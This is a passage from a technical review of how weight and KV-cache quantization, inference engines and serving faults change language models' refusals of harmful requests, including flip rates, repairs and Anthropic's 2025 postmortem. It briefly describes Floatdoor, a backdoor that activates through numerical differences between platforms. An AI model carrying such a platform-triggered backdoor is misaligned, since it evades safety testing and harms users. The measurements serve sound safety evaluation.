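Rounding might also damage the refusal direction, the pattern of activations that Arditi and colleagues found to control refusal. In *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) looked for this direction in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B after 8-bit quantization and after AWQ. In every quantized copy, it was most effective at the same layer and token position as in the original. According to Kaya, its cosine similarity to the original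 direction was above 0.99, where 1 means no rotation. Removing the direction still suppressed refusals, and adding it still made the models refuse harmless requests.

Pruning, which sets some weights to zero, usually moved the direction to a different layer or token position. Chhabra and Khalili suggest that this shift explains why pruned models tend to be less safe than quantized ones. But their data don't always fit this explanation. One pruned version of Llama 2 fulfilled 17% of plain harmful requests, compared with 16% for the original, even though its direction had moved.

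Kadadekar repeated the measurement on the 11 AWQ and GPTQ copies from the audit, many of which had lost a large share of their refusals. The cosine was above 0.97 in all of them. In the AWQ copy of Mistral 7B it was 0.999, a rotation of less than 3 degrees, but that copy's refusal rate had fallen by 16 points.

A second probe looked for safety-related neurons, defined as the 5% in each tested layer whose activations differed most between harmful and harmless prompts. Quantization changed their activations 1.39 times as much as those of other neurons. This is the best evidence that rounding affects safety most, but neurons picked for large differences may also have large activations, in which case larger absolute errors would be expected anyway. Banterhearts' *Technical Report 146* (2026), a longer account of the same probes, gives the ratio for each copy. The lowest, 1.19, is for the GPTQ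 copy of Phi-2, whose refusal rate had fallen by 55 points.

Uncertainty about the first token did not predict changes in refusals any better. It rose slightly in the AWQ copy of Llama 3.2 1B and fell sharply in the GPTQ copy, though the refusal rate dropped by more than 60 points in both.

Kadadekar concludes that none of these probes identifies the dangerous copies, based on a comparison of the seven AWQ and GPTQ copies that met the hidden-danger rule with the other four. But those four had also lost refusals, so the test did not compare failing copies with sound ones. Correlating the probes with the refusal losses is a fairer check. The correlation is about −0.5 for the cosine, meaning that copies with more rotation tended to lose more refusals, and about −0.1 for the neuron ratio. With 11 copies, neither is distinguishable from zero. The neuron ratio looks uninformative, but the cosine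 might show a weak relationship in a larger sample.

Kaya measured how far each copy's activations had moved along the refusal direction, which a cosine doesn't measure. In the two copies whose behavior shifted, the movement had the expected sign. However, MXFP4 and one of the Gaussian errors moved Qwen2.5-3B nearly as far without making it more compliant.

A model's recognition of danger can also change without a matching change in its replies. In *Silent Alarm*, Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026) extracted safety-related words from a model's activations just before it began to reply. They computed how often these words were more prominent for a dangerous prompt than for a harmless one that sounded alarming. For Qwen3-1.7B, this score fell from 0.895 at 16 bits to about 0.854 at 4 bits, but the share of harmful replies went from 20.4% to 18.8%. In Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, words associated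 with complying became more prominent on dangerous prompts, but harmful replies did not increase in those models either.

### Which explanation fits best

The explanation that best fits the evidence is that the pattern of rounding error changes replies where the model was close to the line between refusing and complying. This can shift refusals in either direction, and it explains why files of the same size can differ. At 5.00 bits per weight, plain rounding in groups of 32 made Qwen2.5-3B 4.1 points more compliant in Kaya's forced start, while llama.cpp's Q4_K_M, made without an importance matrix, shifted compliance by a statistically insignificant −1.2 points. Labels still changed for 15.8% of prompts under Q4_K_M, but changes in opposite directions nearly cancelled out.

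Fragility is part of the explanation, since a random disturbance of this size can move refusals by 7 points in either direction. There are also signs that a model can tend to shift in one direction under different kinds of error. In Llama, MXFP4's errors have almost nothing in common with those of plain rounding (a cosine of 0.07), yet MXFP4 lowered compliance with jailbreaks by 16 points. GPTQ lowered it by 5 points, and the three shuffled errors lowered it by an average of nearly 5. AWQ and Q4_K_M had no clear effect.

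In *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLMs?*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues compared 50 pairs of 3-bit and 4-bit methods on models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. The methods made their largest errors on much the same texts, with an average correlation of 0.82. Different quantized versions of a model may therefore make errors on the same prompts. But the study measured the size of errors on ordinary web text, so it doesn't show that different methods change refusals in the same direction.

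Kaya's matched errors cover only two combinations of model and condition, with one greedy reply per prompt, usually cut off at 128 tokens. Nobody has reported the same experiment on a large model, where wider margins might make the shifts smaller. The results from three small models show that equal bit width doesn't guarantee equal refusals, since one counterexample is enough, but they can't establish how often a 4-bit copy shifts or whether it shifts more often towards compliance than towards refusal.

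## Quantizing the KV cache

Weight quantization produces a new file. A server can also save memory by rounding numbers the model computes while it runs, usually those in the KV cache, because the cache grows with every token of every conversation.

For each token, every layer stores a key and a value for each of its *KV heads*, which are parallel parts of the attention step. The cache therefore needs

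$$\text{bytes}=2\times L\times H\times d\times b\times T$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, $H$ the number of KV heads per layer, $d$ the length of each key or value, $b$ the bytes per number, and $T$ the total number of tokens in all conversations in progress. The 2 counts keys and values.

Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, each with 8 KV heads of length 128. At 16 bits per number, each token takes 128 KiB of cache. One conversation of 131,072 tokens, or sixteen of 8,192 tokens each, fills 16 GiB, which is more than the model's weights take. The same cache takes 8 GiB at 8 bits per number and 4.5 GiB with NVFP4, which uses 4.5 bits per number.

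A smaller cache can also make the server faster, because the model reads the whole cache for every new token. *The State of FP8 KV-Cache and Attention Quantization in vLLM*, by Kübler, Kurtić and colleagues, reports 15% more output per second from Llama 3.1 8B with an 8-bit cache when the server handled eight simultaneous requests of about 20,000 tokens each.

### A launch setting that leaves the file alone

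In vLLM, the operator sets the cache precision with an option when starting the server. This option doesn't change the weights file, so a customer who verifies the file's checksum or signature can't tell whether the cache holds 16 bits per number or 4.

The common choice is 8-bit floating point, or FP8. vLLM's *Quantized KV Cache* lists two versions, E4M3 and E5M2, named after their numbers of exponent and mantissa bits. Kübler and colleagues consider FP8 ready to be the default starting point for many long-context deployments, but their tests covered reasoning and long-context tasks, not refusals. vLLM now has 4-bit formats as well. In *Fast 4-bit KV-Cache Decoding on Hopper GPUs Without FP4 Hardware*, Zhang (2026) found that one of them, NVFP4, ran slower than FP8 on NVIDIA's H200, so operators of such GPUs would choose it mainly to save memory. Zhang lists no options below 4 bits.

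### How one large channel erases the others

A *channel* is one position in the key or value vector. Some channels hold much larger numbers than the rest and have the same effect as the outlier in a block of weights. The table shows three channels over three tokens, rounded to 4-bit codes from −7 to 7. *Per-tensor* scaling uses one scale for the whole tensor, while *per-channel* scaling gives each channel its own.

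| Channel | Original values | One shared scale (1.0) | Own scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.35, −0.22, 0.11 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.35, −0.20, 0.10 |
| B | −0.13, 0.28, 0.05 | 0, 0, 0 | −0.12, 0.28, 0.04 |
| C | 7.0, 6.2, 6.7 | 7, 6, 7 | 7, 6, 7 |

Channel C sets the shared scale, so everything in A and B becomes zero. Giving each token its own scale doesn't help, since every token includes a large value from C. Scaling each channel separately helps, but the engine needs a block of tokens before it can set the scales. Zhang notes that serving engines' caches aren't laid out for per-channel scaling.

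FP8, like the 4-bit floating-point formats, has finer steps for small values than for large ones. Between 4 and 8, E4M3 has steps of 0.5 and E5M2 has steps of 1, while 8-bit integer codes spread evenly from −7 to 7 would have steps of about 0.055. Two 8-bit caches can therefore damage the same model to different degrees.

### Refusals in eleven models

*Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* covers eleven chat models of 3.8 to 72 billion parameters and 1,894 prompts. The prompts include 840 harmful requests from the test sets AdvBench and HarmBench, 450 that test over-refusal, 541 that test instruction-following, and 63 written by the researchers. The main tests kept the weights at 16 bits and simulated a quantized cache by rounding keys and values with a separate scale and offset for each token. A judge model labelled the replies as refusals or compliance, and its labels matched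 human labels on 94% of a sample of 200.

The researchers compared replies prompt by prompt and reported the share of the original refusals that turned into compliance:

$$\text{ConditionalFlip}=\frac{\text{prompts refused at 16 bits and fulfilled at } b \text{ bits}}{\text{prompts refused at 16 bits}}$$

These are the results on the 520 AdvBench prompts for eight of the models.

| Model | 8-bit cache | 4-bit | 3-bit | 2-bit |
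|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.2% | 90.3% | 80.6% | 80.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 2.7% | 15.2% | 17.1% | 80.2% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.6% | 4.8% | 43.7% | 98.0% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 0.0% | 3.7% | 51.6% | 85.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.2% | 0.8% | 1.7% | 58.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 91.8% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.0% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 98.4% |

Qwen2.5-7B broke down at 6 bits, Phi and DeepSeek at 3, and Llama and Gemma only at 2. No bit width below 8 was safe for every model. The larger Qwen and Mistral models tolerated lower precision than the smaller ones but still failed at 2 bits.

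The study's best-known result is that Mistral-7B loses 15.2% of its refusals with a 4-bit cache, while its perplexity is only 1.03 times the original. The 15.2% comes from 50 prompts that the model fulfilled with the 4-bit cache, out of 328 that it had refused with a 16-bit cache. But it also refused about 44 prompts that it had previously fulfilled, so its refusal rate fell only from 63.1% to 61.9%. The churn is 18% and the shift is −1.2 points. The operator can't assume that a particular refusal still holds, but the model is barely less safe on average.

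Comparing perplexity with the overall refusal rate gives a fairer idea of which losses are silent.

| Model and cache | Perplexity relative to 16-bit | Refusal rate, 16-bit | Refusal rate, quantized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, 4-bit | 1.03 | 63.1% | 61.9% |
| Yi-1.5-9B, 3-bit | 1.26 | 91.9% | 74.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B, 3-bit | 1.52 | 99.0% | 98.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 3-bit | 4.8 | 93.1% | 96.3% |
| DeepSeek-7B, 3-bit | 9.1 | 93.8% | 47.7% |
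| Qwen2.5-7B, 4-bit | about 6,900 | 99.0% | 10.0% |

Yi is the best example of a silent loss, because its refusal rate fell 17 points while its perplexity rose only modestly. Gemma's perplexity rose more, but its refusal rate held steady. A perplexity threshold therefore can't separate safe settings from unsafe ones, although it would have caught the worst failures, including Qwen's.

**Over-refusal.** XSTest, the over-refusal set, has 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous and 200 harmful ones. At 4 bits, the refusal rate on the harmless prompts changed by at most 2 percentage points in every model except Qwen2.5-7B. At 3 bits, Llama 3.1 8B mostly became more cautious. It refused 30.4% of the harmless prompts, up from 7.6%, and complied with only 6.8% of the harmful ones it had previously refused. At 2 bits, Yi-1.5-9B refused 85.2% of the harmless prompts, up from 2.0%, but complied with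 54.9% of the harmful ones it had previously refused.

The researchers interpret the 2-bit pattern as a loss of the ability to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. But the models had also lost much of their ability to write, with perplexities from about 100 to over 90,000, and a judge that must choose between "refused" and "complied" has no suitable label for gibberish. Qwen2.5-7B with a 4-bit cache was labelled as refusing 97.2% of harmless prompts but only 10% of AdvBench's harmful ones, which looks more like an artifact of labelling broken text than the model's actual refusal behavior.

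### Which channels carry refusal

To find the cause, the researchers rounded one layer's cache at a time to 3 bits with a single shared scale. In Qwen2.5-7B, rounding the first layer alone flipped 68.8% of refusals. In Yi-1.5-9B, 33 of the 48 layers each flipped more than 10% when rounded alone. Rounding only the keys caused most of the damage in eight of nine models.

They then gave each channel of the most sensitive layer its own scale and measured how much of the damage disappeared, a quantity they call *Per-Channel Reduction* (PCR):

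$$\text{PCR}=1-\frac{\text{flip rate with a scale per channel}}{\text{flip rate with one shared scale}}$$

For Qwen2.5-7B the flip rate fell from 68.8% to 31.2%, a PCR of about 55%. For Gemma 2 it fell from 5.4% to zero, a PCR of 100%.

*The Channel Geometry of Refusal*, the companion paper by Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, sorts models into three failure modes. In *outlier-crushes-safety*, refusal depends on small channels like A and B in the example, so separate scales restore it. In *outlier-as-safety*, refusal depends on the large channels themselves, and separate scales hardly help. In *multi-layer dilution*, damage accumulates over many layers, so repairing one layer isn't enough.

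A formula for the rounding error supports the first two modes. If $R_c$ is the range of channel $c$, $R$ the largest range in the layer, and $S$ the set of channels that matter for refusal, separate scales remove this share of the squared error in $S$:

$$1-\frac{\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{c\in S}R_c^2}{R^2}$$

The share approaches 1 if the important channels are all small and 0 if they are all as large as the largest channel. However, the formula describes error in the stored numbers, and the link between that error and refusals is an assumption.

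The evidence for outlier-as-safety is thin. The researchers set its upper limit at a PCR of 30%, but the lowest value in their eleven models was 50%. Qwen2.5-7B, which they treat as the closest case, may also be failing for a more general reason. Zhang found that it solved 1.5% of 200 mathematics problems with an FP8 cache in vLLM and 72.0% when the first layer's cache stayed at 16 bits. Zhang traces that layer's large key channels to a constant offset inherited from the base model, although the offset's size doesn't predict which Qwen models fail. Such a model probably loses many other abilities along with refusal.

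This also counts against the companion paper's claim that post-training determines how concentrated refusal is. In Zhang's tests, two small Qwen models trained to imitate DeepSeek's R1 collapsed under FP8, while a Llama model with the same training did not. At least for this failure, the base model seems to matter more than post-training.

### The diagnostic and the repair

The researchers turned these measurements into a procedure that takes about 35 GPU-minutes and no training:

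1. Quantize one layer's cache at a time and count flipped refusals on at least 50 prompts.
2. Count how many layers are sensitive.
3. Measure PCR at the most sensitive layer with 20 prompts.
4. Keep the sensitive layers at 16 bits if PCR is low, use a separate scale for every 64 channels (*Group-64*) if it is high, and combine the two in between or when many layers are sensitive.

The "20-prompt diagnostic" is thus only the third step, and it is noisy. When the researchers repeatedly drew 20 prompts for Mistral-7B, the middle 90% of PCR values ranged from 0 to 100%. For Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2, most draws contained no flips, which leaves PCR undefined. The researchers recommend adding prompts when the estimate is too uncertain to guide the choice of repair.

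The repairs themselves worked well on AdvBench:

| Model and cache | Repair | Flips before | Flips after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, 4-bit | first 2 layers at 16 bits | 90.3% | 1.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B, 2-bit | Group-64 | 91.8% | 2.7% |
| DeepSeek-7B, 3-bit | Group-64 | 51.6% | 7.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, 3-bit | first 15 layers at 16 bits | 43.8% | 6.9% |
| Mistral-7B, 4-bit | Group-64 | 15.2% | 7.3% |

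The headline recovery of up to 97% matches Gemma's result, while Mistral recovered about half. The procedure also chose the better repair for OLMo-2 7B, which comes from a model family not used to develop the procedure. PCR predicted the size of the benefit less well. KIVI, a published method that gives each key channel its own scale, cut Gemma's flips at 2 bits from 91.8% to 2.9%. It cut DeepSeek's only from 85.2% to 66.4%, even though DeepSeek's PCR was 87.5%.

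Keeping layers at 16 bits uses more memory than the study reports. The study gives an overhead of 7% for Qwen, but that is the share of layers kept at 16 bits (2 of 28). Storing those layers at 16 bits instead of 4 makes the whole cache about 21% larger. The repair for Phi raises the cache's average from 3 bits per number to about 9. A plain 8-bit cache would be smaller, and it flipped only 0.6% of Phi's refusals.

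### Tests in real serving software

Most of these results come from simulated rounding. In an actual vLLM run, Qwen2.5-7B refused 99 of 100 AdvBench prompts with a 16-bit cache, 93 with an FP8 cache in E4M3 format and 69 with one in E5M2 format. The E5M2 drop is far too large to be chance. Simulated 8-bit rounding had flipped only 0.2% of refusals, so it poorly predicted the effect of FP8 on this model.

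Kadadekar (2026), in *Technical Report 145*, found no significant loss of safety with an E4M3 cache in vLLM. The experiment produced 24,054 records from Llama 3.2 1B and 3B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. Their safety scores fell by 0.4, 0.6 and 3.1 points respectively, and 80 labels changed towards unsafe while 65 changed towards safe. But the score combines refusals with questions about bias and common falsehoods, so it could hide a change in refusals alone. On the experiment's 100 AdvBench prompts, Qwen2.5-1.5B lost 6 points, the same as the 7B model in its family, though the sample is too small to be sure of the size of the drop.

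A developer's own test is consistent with Kadadekar's. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that the version with FP8 weights and an FP8 cache refused or redirected 89.7% of harmful requests, compared with 88.9% for the 16-bit version, and that compliance with harmless requests was practically unchanged. These are overall rates, so opposite changes on individual requests could have largely cancelled out.

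E4M3 therefore looks fairly safe for most of the tested models, with Qwen2.5 the main reason for caution. E5M2 needs a refusal test before use. The evidence is weakest for long contexts, where operators gain most from compression. Kadadekar tested contexts of up to 2,048 tokens. The simulated 4-bit tests added up to 8,192 tokens of filler and found no steady worsening, but both are far short of the 128,000-token contexts at which the cache often takes up most of a GPU's memory.

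## Changing the inference engine, hardware or serving settings

A model can reply differently in another engine, on another GPU or under other settings, even with the weights and the KV cache at 16 bits. One cause is rounding drift, which comes from doing the same sums in a different order. Engines also have different default settings, and some have bugs. The cause matters for safety behavior because drift mostly changes choices between options with nearly equal scores, while a wrong setting or a bug can change a choice even when one option scored much higher.

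### Why the order of a sum matters

Computers round after each addition, so the result can depend on the order. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post by Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab, became the standard explanation. A summary of *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives this example:

$$(0.1+10^{20})-10^{20}=0 \qquad\qquad 0.1+(10^{20}-10^{20})=0.1$$

On the left, rounding drops the 0.1 because it is so small compared with $10^{20}$. Numbers inside a model are far less extreme, but 16-bit formats keep few digits. Between 1,024 and 2,048, float16 can represent only whole numbers, so adding 0.4 to 1,024 twice leaves 1,024, while adding 0.8 once gives 1,025. GPUs often keep running totals at higher precision, which reduces these errors but doesn't remove them.

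Each number that a layer produces is a sum of many products. A *kernel*, the small GPU program that computes the sum, splits it into pieces and adds them up. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that fast kernels choose the order of addition according to the shape of the input, which includes the number of requests in the batch. The same request can therefore produce slightly different logits when it is processed alone than when it is batched with others. Thinking Machines Lab, quoted by Willison, names this as the main reason hosted models vary between identical requests, because batch size changes with server load.

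A difference in the last digit matters when two tokens are nearly tied. Bfloat16 values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so a logit of 20.06 rounds to 20.0 and one of 20.07 rounds to 20.125. An error of 0.01 can therefore change which token greedy decoding picks, and the rest of the reply depends on that token. In 32-bit format, values in this range are only about two millionths apart.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, measured the effect of numerical precision by running greedy decoding under twelve combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. They tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, on the AIME 2024 mathematics test. The standard deviation of its accuracy was up to 9 percentage points in bfloat16 and almost zero in 32-bit format. The test has only 30 problems, so 9 points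 is fewer than three problems.

Long replies have more chances to diverge. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) compared runs under varying server load and found that at most 0.7 to 1.5% of items changed between right and wrong on short classification tasks, against 9.8% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that models solve in steps. If each token had a one-in-a-thousand chance of changing, a 10-token reply would change 1% of the time and a 300-token reply 26% of the time. An ordinary chat model usually settles on a refusal within its first few tokens, so drift has few chances to change the decision, but a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it decides.

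### Changed text and changed answers

In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) changed one component of vLLM at a time. One experiment replaced the FlashAttention kernels with FlashInfer, which computes the same attention formula. Another turned on prefix caching, which reuses stored keys and values when a new prompt starts with the same text as an earlier one. The table gives the share of mathematics prompts for which the output text changed under greedy decoding.

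| Model | Rerun with the same kernels | Other attention kernels | Prefix caching on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.9% | 55.1% | 51.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | not measured | 39.1% | 41.5% |
| Mistral 7B | not measured | 43.0% | 30.0% |

Repeating a run without changing anything altered under 1% of replies, so the kernels caused the change in Qwen's text.

Few of the text changes affected whether the answer was correct. In a further test of prefix caching on three models, Verma found that the text changed on 34 to 47% of prompts, but only 1 to 2% of answers went from right to wrong, and about as many, or slightly more, went from wrong to right. Average accuracy changed by between −0.1 and +0.9 points. Switching attention kernels changed Qwen's accuracy from 90.2% to 92.6%, a difference of six questions out of 256, which Verma rightly doesn't treat as evidence that one library is better. Comparing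 texts therefore greatly overstates how much drift changes results, at least in mathematics.

### Five engines against a reference

Pape and colleagues compared whole engines. They ran five models of 4 to 30 billion parameters in llama.cpp, LMDeploy, Ollama, SGLang and vLLM, with Hugging Face's transformers library as the reference. To isolate the engine, they:

- loaded every model in float16 on the same type of GPU, an NVIDIA H100;
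- used greedy decoding and processed one request at a time;
- applied the chat template themselves, so that each engine received finished text;
- averaged over twelve random seeds.

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had the largest spread on any benchmark, 16.6 points on GSM8K. The last column of the table gives the same model's attack success rate on JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests.

| Engine | Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | DeepSeek distill 7B, GSM8K | DeepSeek distill 7B, attack success |
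|---|---|---|---|
| transformers (reference) | 84.2% | 78.5% | 48.9% |
| llama.cpp | 84.2% | 78.2% | 48.2% |
| SGLang | 84.2% | 78.2% | 47.1% |
| vLLM | 83.9% | 78.3% | 51.8% |
| LMDeploy | 84.5% | 73.5% | 47.3% |
| Ollama | 74.3% | 61.9% | 42.9% |

Four of the six programs gave DeepSeek mathematics scores within 0.3 points of each other. Almost all of the 16.6-point spread came from two Ollama defaults. Ollama added a start-of-sequence token to the finished prompt, even in the mode meant to leave text unchanged. LMDeploy also added this token for DeepSeek. Ollama's other default was a *repetition penalty* of 1.1, which makes tokens that have already appeared less likely. In its usual form, the penalty divides a positive logit by 1.1, so a logit of 20 falls to 18.2. By comparison, most engines' log-probabilities differed from the reference by less than 0.01 on average, as long as the texts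 still matched.

In Ollama, removing the extra token raised DeepSeek's score by 7.4 points, and removing the penalty raised it by 11.7. For Llama, the gains were 8.3 and 1.7 points. Pape and colleagues removed one default at a time, so adding the gains only roughly estimates the effect of removing both, but the totals are enough to close the gaps of 16.6 points for DeepSeek and 9.9 for Llama. In LMDeploy, removing the token brought DeepSeek's score to 78.2%, similar to its scores in the other engines.

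After these corrections, only numerical drift remained. On GPQA, a set of 198 science questions, disabling prefix caching or changing how an engine breaks exact ties moved accuracy by up to 3.5 points, or seven questions, in no consistent direction. The researchers found no single layer responsible. Small differences built up from layer to layer until a different token became the most likely.

Changing the hardware affected scores less than changing the engine did. When the researchers repeated the GSM8K test on NVIDIA's L40 GPUs, no engine's score moved by more than about one point for either model. This is compatible with the much larger variation that Yuan and colleagues found, because GSM8K has 1,319 questions and needs shorter replies than AIME.

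### How much the defaults contribute

In *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect*, Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of default settings from other causes more systematically. They tested three chat models, each with about one billion parameters, on six benchmarks in five frameworks, using four sets of generation settings.

The clearest comparison is between calling the same loaded model directly and calling it through Hugging Face's *pipeline* wrapper. None of 33 comparisons differed significantly under greedy decoding, 2 did with sampling at identical settings, and 19 did with each framework's own defaults. The weights, kernels and hardware were the same throughout, so the defaults caused nearly all of the 19 differences.

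Some differences persisted under greedy decoding. Llama 3.2 1B's scores differed from the direct call by an average of 5.5 points in Ollama and 4.9 in LangChain, a wrapper that formats prompts its own way. Gemma 3 1B's scores never differed by more than one point. Qwen2.5 1.5B's scores differed by 2.5 points in vLLM, which Masoudian and colleagues attribute to vLLM's kernels. But the greedy settings they list don't fix the repetition penalty, so a different default could also be the cause.

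The study estimates that the framework accounts for about 39% of the variation a user sees with default settings, and that sampling noise and differing defaults account for the rest. Besides numerical rounding, the 39% includes the effects of prompt handling and of Ollama's weights, which came from a separately converted file. The benchmarks cover facts and social bias, so the study can't show whether refusals vary as much.

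### Do refusals change?

The attack success rates in the engine comparison are the most direct evidence on whether changing the inference engine affects safety behavior. DeepSeek's rate ranged from 42.9% in Ollama to 51.8% in vLLM. Llama 3.1 8B's rate was 2.0% in every engine.

The spread is much larger than the variation between seeds. The standard deviation across seeds was at most 1.3 points in any engine, so each average is accurate to a few tenths of a point on these prompts. But running the same prompts with new seeds doesn't show how results would vary on other prompts. JailbreakBench's standard set has 100 harmful requests, and at that size two independent rates near 50% would need to differ by about 14 points to rule out chance. The comparison is more precise than that because the engines received the same requests, but calculating how much more would require the results for individual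 prompts. The 8.9-point difference between the two setups is therefore real on this test set, but it is an uncertain estimate of the difference for harmful requests in general.

The figure also does not measure drift. Its low end comes from Ollama, where two defaults had already cut the model's mathematics score by 16.6 points. Those defaults may also explain much of the lower attack success, but Pape and colleagues tested removing them only on mathematics and science questions. Without Ollama, the spread is 4.7 points. The DeepSeek model also fulfils about half of the harmful requests, so many of its decisions are close, and it reasons at length before answering, which gives its output many chances to diverge. Llama refuses almost all the requests and had no measurable spread.

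Batching seems to matter even less. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (2026) compared refusals to the same prompts under different batch conditions. It found no overall effect in a test that could detect a shift of 4.7 points. A few replies changed between safe and unsafe, more often to unsafe. As with weight rounding, noise alone could produce that imbalance in a model that refuses most harmful requests. The changes disappeared when vLLM used kernels whose results don't depend on the batch.

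An attacker could train a model so that drift has a much larger effect on its behavior. *Floatdoor* (Loose and colleagues, 2026), cited by Pape and colleagues, uses numerical differences between platforms to activate a *backdoor*, a hidden behavior that appears only under a chosen condition. A safety test on one platform could miss a backdoor that activates on another.

### Anthropic's three serving faults in 2025

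Commercial services run into the same problems. Anthropic serves its Claude models on NVIDIA GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. In August and early September 2025, three overlapping faults lowered the quality of some replies, as the company explained in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025).

From August 5, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went by mistake to servers that Anthropic had set up for an upcoming version with a context window of one million tokens. This initially affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine change in load balancing on August 29 raised the share, which peaked at 16% in the worst hour of August 31. On Amazon's Bedrock service, the peak was 0.18%. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. After one request went to the wrong server, follow-up messages tended to go there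 too.

**Corrupted output.** On August 25, a misconfiguration of the TPU servers began giving high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. English replies sometimes contained Thai or Chinese characters, and code had obvious syntax errors. The error affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until August 28 and Sonnet 4 until September 2.

**A compiler error in token selection.** Claude samples each token from a shortlist of the most probable ones. Anthropic built the shortlist with an approximate *top-k* operation, which finds the $k$ highest-scoring tokens quickly but may make mistakes near the bottom of the list. The model computed its probabilities in bfloat16, but the TPU compiler converted some steps to 32 bits. Different steps could then rank different tokens as the most probable, and the most probable token was sometimes dropped from the shortlist. Engineers worked around one form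 of the problem in December 2024. They removed the workaround in late August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the cause. Removing it exposed a deeper bug in the approximate operation, which returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The error appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran nearby and whether debugging tools were on. It affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), and probably some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 requests. Anthropic switched to an exact top-k operation, which was slightly slower.

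Anthropic's routine checks missed all three faults. The company admitted that its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting" (quoted in Willison, 2025), partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Averages can also hide such faults. If 0.8% of requests go wrong and half of those fail a test, the score drops by only 0.4 percentage points. The faults had different symptoms on different platforms, and privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that went wrong. Anthropic has since made its evaluations more sensitive and promised to run them continuously on the production servers. Mike Hearn, a software engineer quoted by InfoQ, objected that the company was relying on more evaluations when it seemed to lack ordinary unit tests of the faulty code.

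All of these accounts document a loss of quality, but none documents a loss of refusals. Anthropic's incident report, *Model output quality* (2025), mentions only "degraded output quality". The postmortem lists safety evaluations among the checks that failed to show the problem. Refusals may have held, or the evaluations may have been too coarse or run on unaffected servers. The compiler error could in principle have affected refusals, because it removed the most likely token no matter how far ahead of the others it was. If a refusal starts with "I" at 99% probability, rounding drift won't change that first token but a bug that deletes "I" will, although the next most likely token might well begin a refusal too.

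Quality complaints can have causes other than the serving software. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026), Anthropic traced a later wave of complaints to three product changes and found its inference layer unaffected.

### Deterministic inference

An engine can avoid run-to-run drift if it always adds numbers in the same order. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines inference as *deterministic* if, for a fixed model and deployment configuration, two requests with the same prompt and initial sampler state produce bit-for-bit identical logits at every position both reach. Other customers' requests, the way the engine splits up a long prompt, and the contents of the cache must not affect the logits.

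vLLM and SGLang offer modes intended to achieve this. Qin and colleagues tested these modes and their own engine, Vosti, with 784 comparisons per model. They varied the batch, the splitting of prompts, the reuse of cached text, and whether the engine processed tokens together or one by one. The table gives the number of exact matches.

| Engine and mode | Attention kernels | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 4B |
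|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, default | FlashAttention 3 | 282 | 78 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant | FlashAttention 3 | 784 | 209 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant | Triton | 784 | 447 |
| SGLang, default | FlashAttention 3 | 269 | 130 |
| SGLang, deterministic | FlashAttention 3 | 784 | 291 |
| SGLang, deterministic | Triton | 402 | 338 |
| Vosti | Triton | 784 | 784 |

The existing modes work fully for Llama in three of four configurations and for Gemma in none. One reason for Gemma's result is that some of its layers use a sliding window, and how FlashAttention 3 handles the window depends on the longest text in the batch. A mismatch means at least one bit differed in the logits, and most such differences wouldn't change the chosen token.

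Vosti fixes its choice of kernels when the engine starts, so load can't change the order of addition. It reuses cached keys and values only after checking that the entire preceding text matches. The researchers also used proof-checking software to prove that scheduling and caching don't change the logits. The proof assumes that the compiler and GPU behave as expected. Vosti currently runs on a single GPU.

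Making output repeatable slows inference. Vosti generates text 1.4 to 3.2 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes, but more slowly than SGLang's deterministic modes or either engine's default mode. It also processes prompts more slowly than both engines. Exact replay may involve turning off CUDA graphs, which launch many GPU operations at once. Verma found that this reduced throughput by 38% in one test of Qwen3-8B.

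For a safety tester, a deterministic engine removes one source of noise. If a reply changes between two runs, the tester knows that something in the setup changed. But the engine resolves each near tie the same way every time, so a model may refuse repeatably even when it was close to complying. Determinism doesn't guarantee correct output either. Qin and colleagues point out that an engine that always returned zeros would meet the definition. The guarantee also holds only for one set of kernels, number formats, compiler and hardware, so two deterministic engines running the same weights can each give a repeatable but different reply to the same harmful request.

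## Merging models and adapters

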